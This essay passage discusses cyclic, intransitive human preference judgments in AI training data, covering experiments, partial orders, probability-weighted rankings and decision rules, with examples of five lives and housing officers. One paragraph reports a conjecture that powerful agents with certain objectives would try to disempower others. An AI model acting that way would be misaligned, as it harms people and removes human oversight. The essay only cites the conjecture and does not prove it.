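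Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 people and confirmed the original pattern, though with smaller effects. But they tested only the rule about removing options, because too few people in the original study had both accepted the opposite of transitivity as a rule and broken it. So the evidence that people correct their own cycles still comes mainly from those 41 violations.

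Other work on money supports the general idea. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments and let them reconsider choices that broke standard axioms. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms.

These results suggest that many people want consistent choices, but not that every consistent ranking would satisfy them. A participant could restore transitivity by changing any one of her three choices, and a model might change a different one than she would. She might also accept the transitivity rule for $30 lotteries but reject it for the five lives. If she judges P1 better than P2, P2 better than P3 and so on, the rule requires her to choose P1 over P5, and so to choose a year of torture.

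In moral cases, people may be more willing to give up a rule. Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, asked 543 people online which principles of population ethics they endorsed and what they thought about specific cases. When the answers conflicted, participants could withdraw the principle, revise their judgment about the case, or leave the conflict unresolved. They were significantly more likely to withdraw the principle than to revise the judgment.

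We can't conclude from this that people would abandon transitivity. The principles in that study included versions of utilitarianism, which are much more controversial than transitivity, and each conflict was between a principle and a case. None of these experiments showed people a cycle in their own moral judgments. A study could show someone all five of her judgments about P1 to P5 and ask which, if any, she wants to withdraw. If nearly everyone withdrew the same one, a developer would have a good reason to overrule it. If people withdrew different ones, the developer would have several rankings to choose from and no evidence of a single correct one.

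### Partial orders and uncertain rankings

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rely on a complete ranking. He starts from results in population ethics by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that several attractive principles together require a cycle of populations, each better than the next. Any scoring of populations must therefore violate at least one of the principles. He argues that learning the scores from the people who supervise the system doesn't avoid the problem, because the same conflicts will appear in their pairwise choices. He also thinks it would be irresponsible for a designer to choose which principle to give up without political agreement.

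One alternative is a partial order. Eckersley proves that resolving a cycle this way requires leaving at least two of its comparisons uncertain, as with the two gaps among the five lives. Even with those gaps, the partial order rules out the year of torture and leaves only P3 and P5. A developer who left different comparisons uncertain could get a different shortlist.

Eckersley suggests that a system choosing between P3 and P5 could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the two as equally good or try to find out more. He doesn't think any of these is ideal, but he expects some to be workable in particular applications.

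His other alternative is to assign probabilities to several complete rankings, which also requires a minimum amount of uncertainty. Every ranking of the five lives reverses at least one of the five judgments, so the probabilities that the judgments are wrong must add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one judgment must therefore have at least a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. For a cycle of n judgments, this minimum is 1/n.

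The share of people who agree with a judgment is not the same as confidence that it is true. A system couldn't even report the earlier percentages for the five lives as its confidence, because no mix of rankings can produce them.

Uncertainty over rankings also leaves open how to act. Suppose a developer gives these invented weights to four rankings:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Judgment it reverses | Weight |
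|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | P5 is better than P1 | 40% |
| P3, P4, P5, P1, P2 | P2 is better than P3 | 20% |
| P4, P5, P1, P2, P3 | P3 is better than P4 | 20% |
| P5, P1, P2, P3, P4 | P4 is better than P5 | 20% |

One rule Eckersley proposes is to choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. P1, the year of torture, has a 40 per cent chance of being best, and no other life has more than a 20 per cent chance. Unless the developer requires a lead of more than 20 percentage points, the system will choose P1, even though it gives a 60 per cent probability to P5 being better.

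Comparing the lives in pairs doesn't help, because the weighted rankings reproduce the original cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. The rankings also don't record how much worse one life is than another, so the system can't take special care to avoid torture. Eckersley recognises this limitation and suggests that future work could measure how seriously an action violates each principle.

He also prefers uncertainty because he conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives generally won't unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. He supports this with political analogies but doesn't prove it. A system could also be uncertain about how to rank five lives and quite certain about everything else.

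### Returning the conflict to people

When a model finds a cycle in people's judgments, a developer can show it to those people. This works best when each person has judged every pair. The housing officer could look at her three decisions together and say whether one point of need should count as significant after all.

Pooled data can contain a cycle that no individual holds, so there may be nobody to ask about it. Suppose two-thirds of officers prefer the Allens to the Baileys, two-thirds prefer the Baileys to the Carters, and two-thirds prefer the Carters to the Allens. Three equal groups with consistent but different rankings could produce these totals, as in Condorcet's example. A population in which two-thirds of officers hold this cycle and the rest hold its reverse would produce the same totals. In the first population, each officer could truthfully say that her own judgments are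 consistent, and the question is how to settle a disagreement between officers.

Raheja and Pochhi report that developers can't identify the different types of people in their data from pairwise choices alone, and need people to rank three or more answers. Rankings would expose disagreement between individuals, but they would hide cycles in each person's judgments, because a ranked list can't contain a cycle. To find both, developers would have to ask each person for every pairwise choice and then for a ranking.

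People can also reflect on the values behind their choices rather than the choices themselves. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They used a language model to interview people about what mattered to them in difficult situations, then asked participants whether one value was wiser than another in a given situation. These judgments form a "moral graph", which links each value to those that participants considered wiser. The method assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, so that following the links leads towards better values. People might accept this more readily than the transitivity of "better than", because wisdom suggests learning something that one wouldn't want to unlearn. But if participants judged value A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, the developer would still have to choose which judgment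 to drop.

Asking people takes time, and some won't resolve the conflict. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants left 17 per cent of their transitivity violations as they were. Across all six rules, they left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40 per cent at the last. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is consistent with people getting tired. A developer would therefore have to ask only about cases that matter.

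The cyclic residual can help her choose them. But reporting it beside the scores, as Jiang and colleagues recommend, won't change the language model's behaviour if training uses only the scores. The residual makes a difference only if she acts on it, for example by sending every medical prompt with a large residual to a doctor before training on it. She would also need other checks, because a shared mistake about two neighbouring options may not create a cycle.

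### When the system has to act

A defender of forced rankings can reply that all these alternatives postpone the decision. The housing office has to give the flat to somebody. If it waits for better evidence about the officer's judgments, the flat stays empty, which no family would choose. A language model has to give some answer to each request, and its developers can't consult a panel about every one.

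This is a good argument for having a decision rule, but a rule can choose one option without ranking them all or replacing the record of what people judged. The office could keep the officer's three judgments on file and adopt a separate rule that decides by need whenever her judgments form a cycle. The Carters would then get the flat. That would overrule her judgment that the Baileys should come before the Carters, but the office could say so, explain why, and change the rule if the Baileys' appeal was persuasive.

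If the office instead trained a single-score model on her choices, which family won could depend on which pairs she had compared most often. The Baileys would have much less to appeal against, because nobody would have decided that the Carters' need mattered more than the Baileys' wait.

A separate rule also has drawbacks. Someone has to write it and may get it wrong, and a fixed rule may omit details that would affect a trained model's scores. For most requests to a language model, the extra work would achieve little. If three adequate summaries of an article form a cycle because readers weigh brevity and detail differently, any of the three will do, and a single score is an easy way to pick one. The case for a separate rule is strongest when the cycle is large and some of the options in it would do serious harm. With the five lives, a developer who wants to exclude the year of torture would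 do better to write a rule against it than to hope that her sampling plan produces the right scores.
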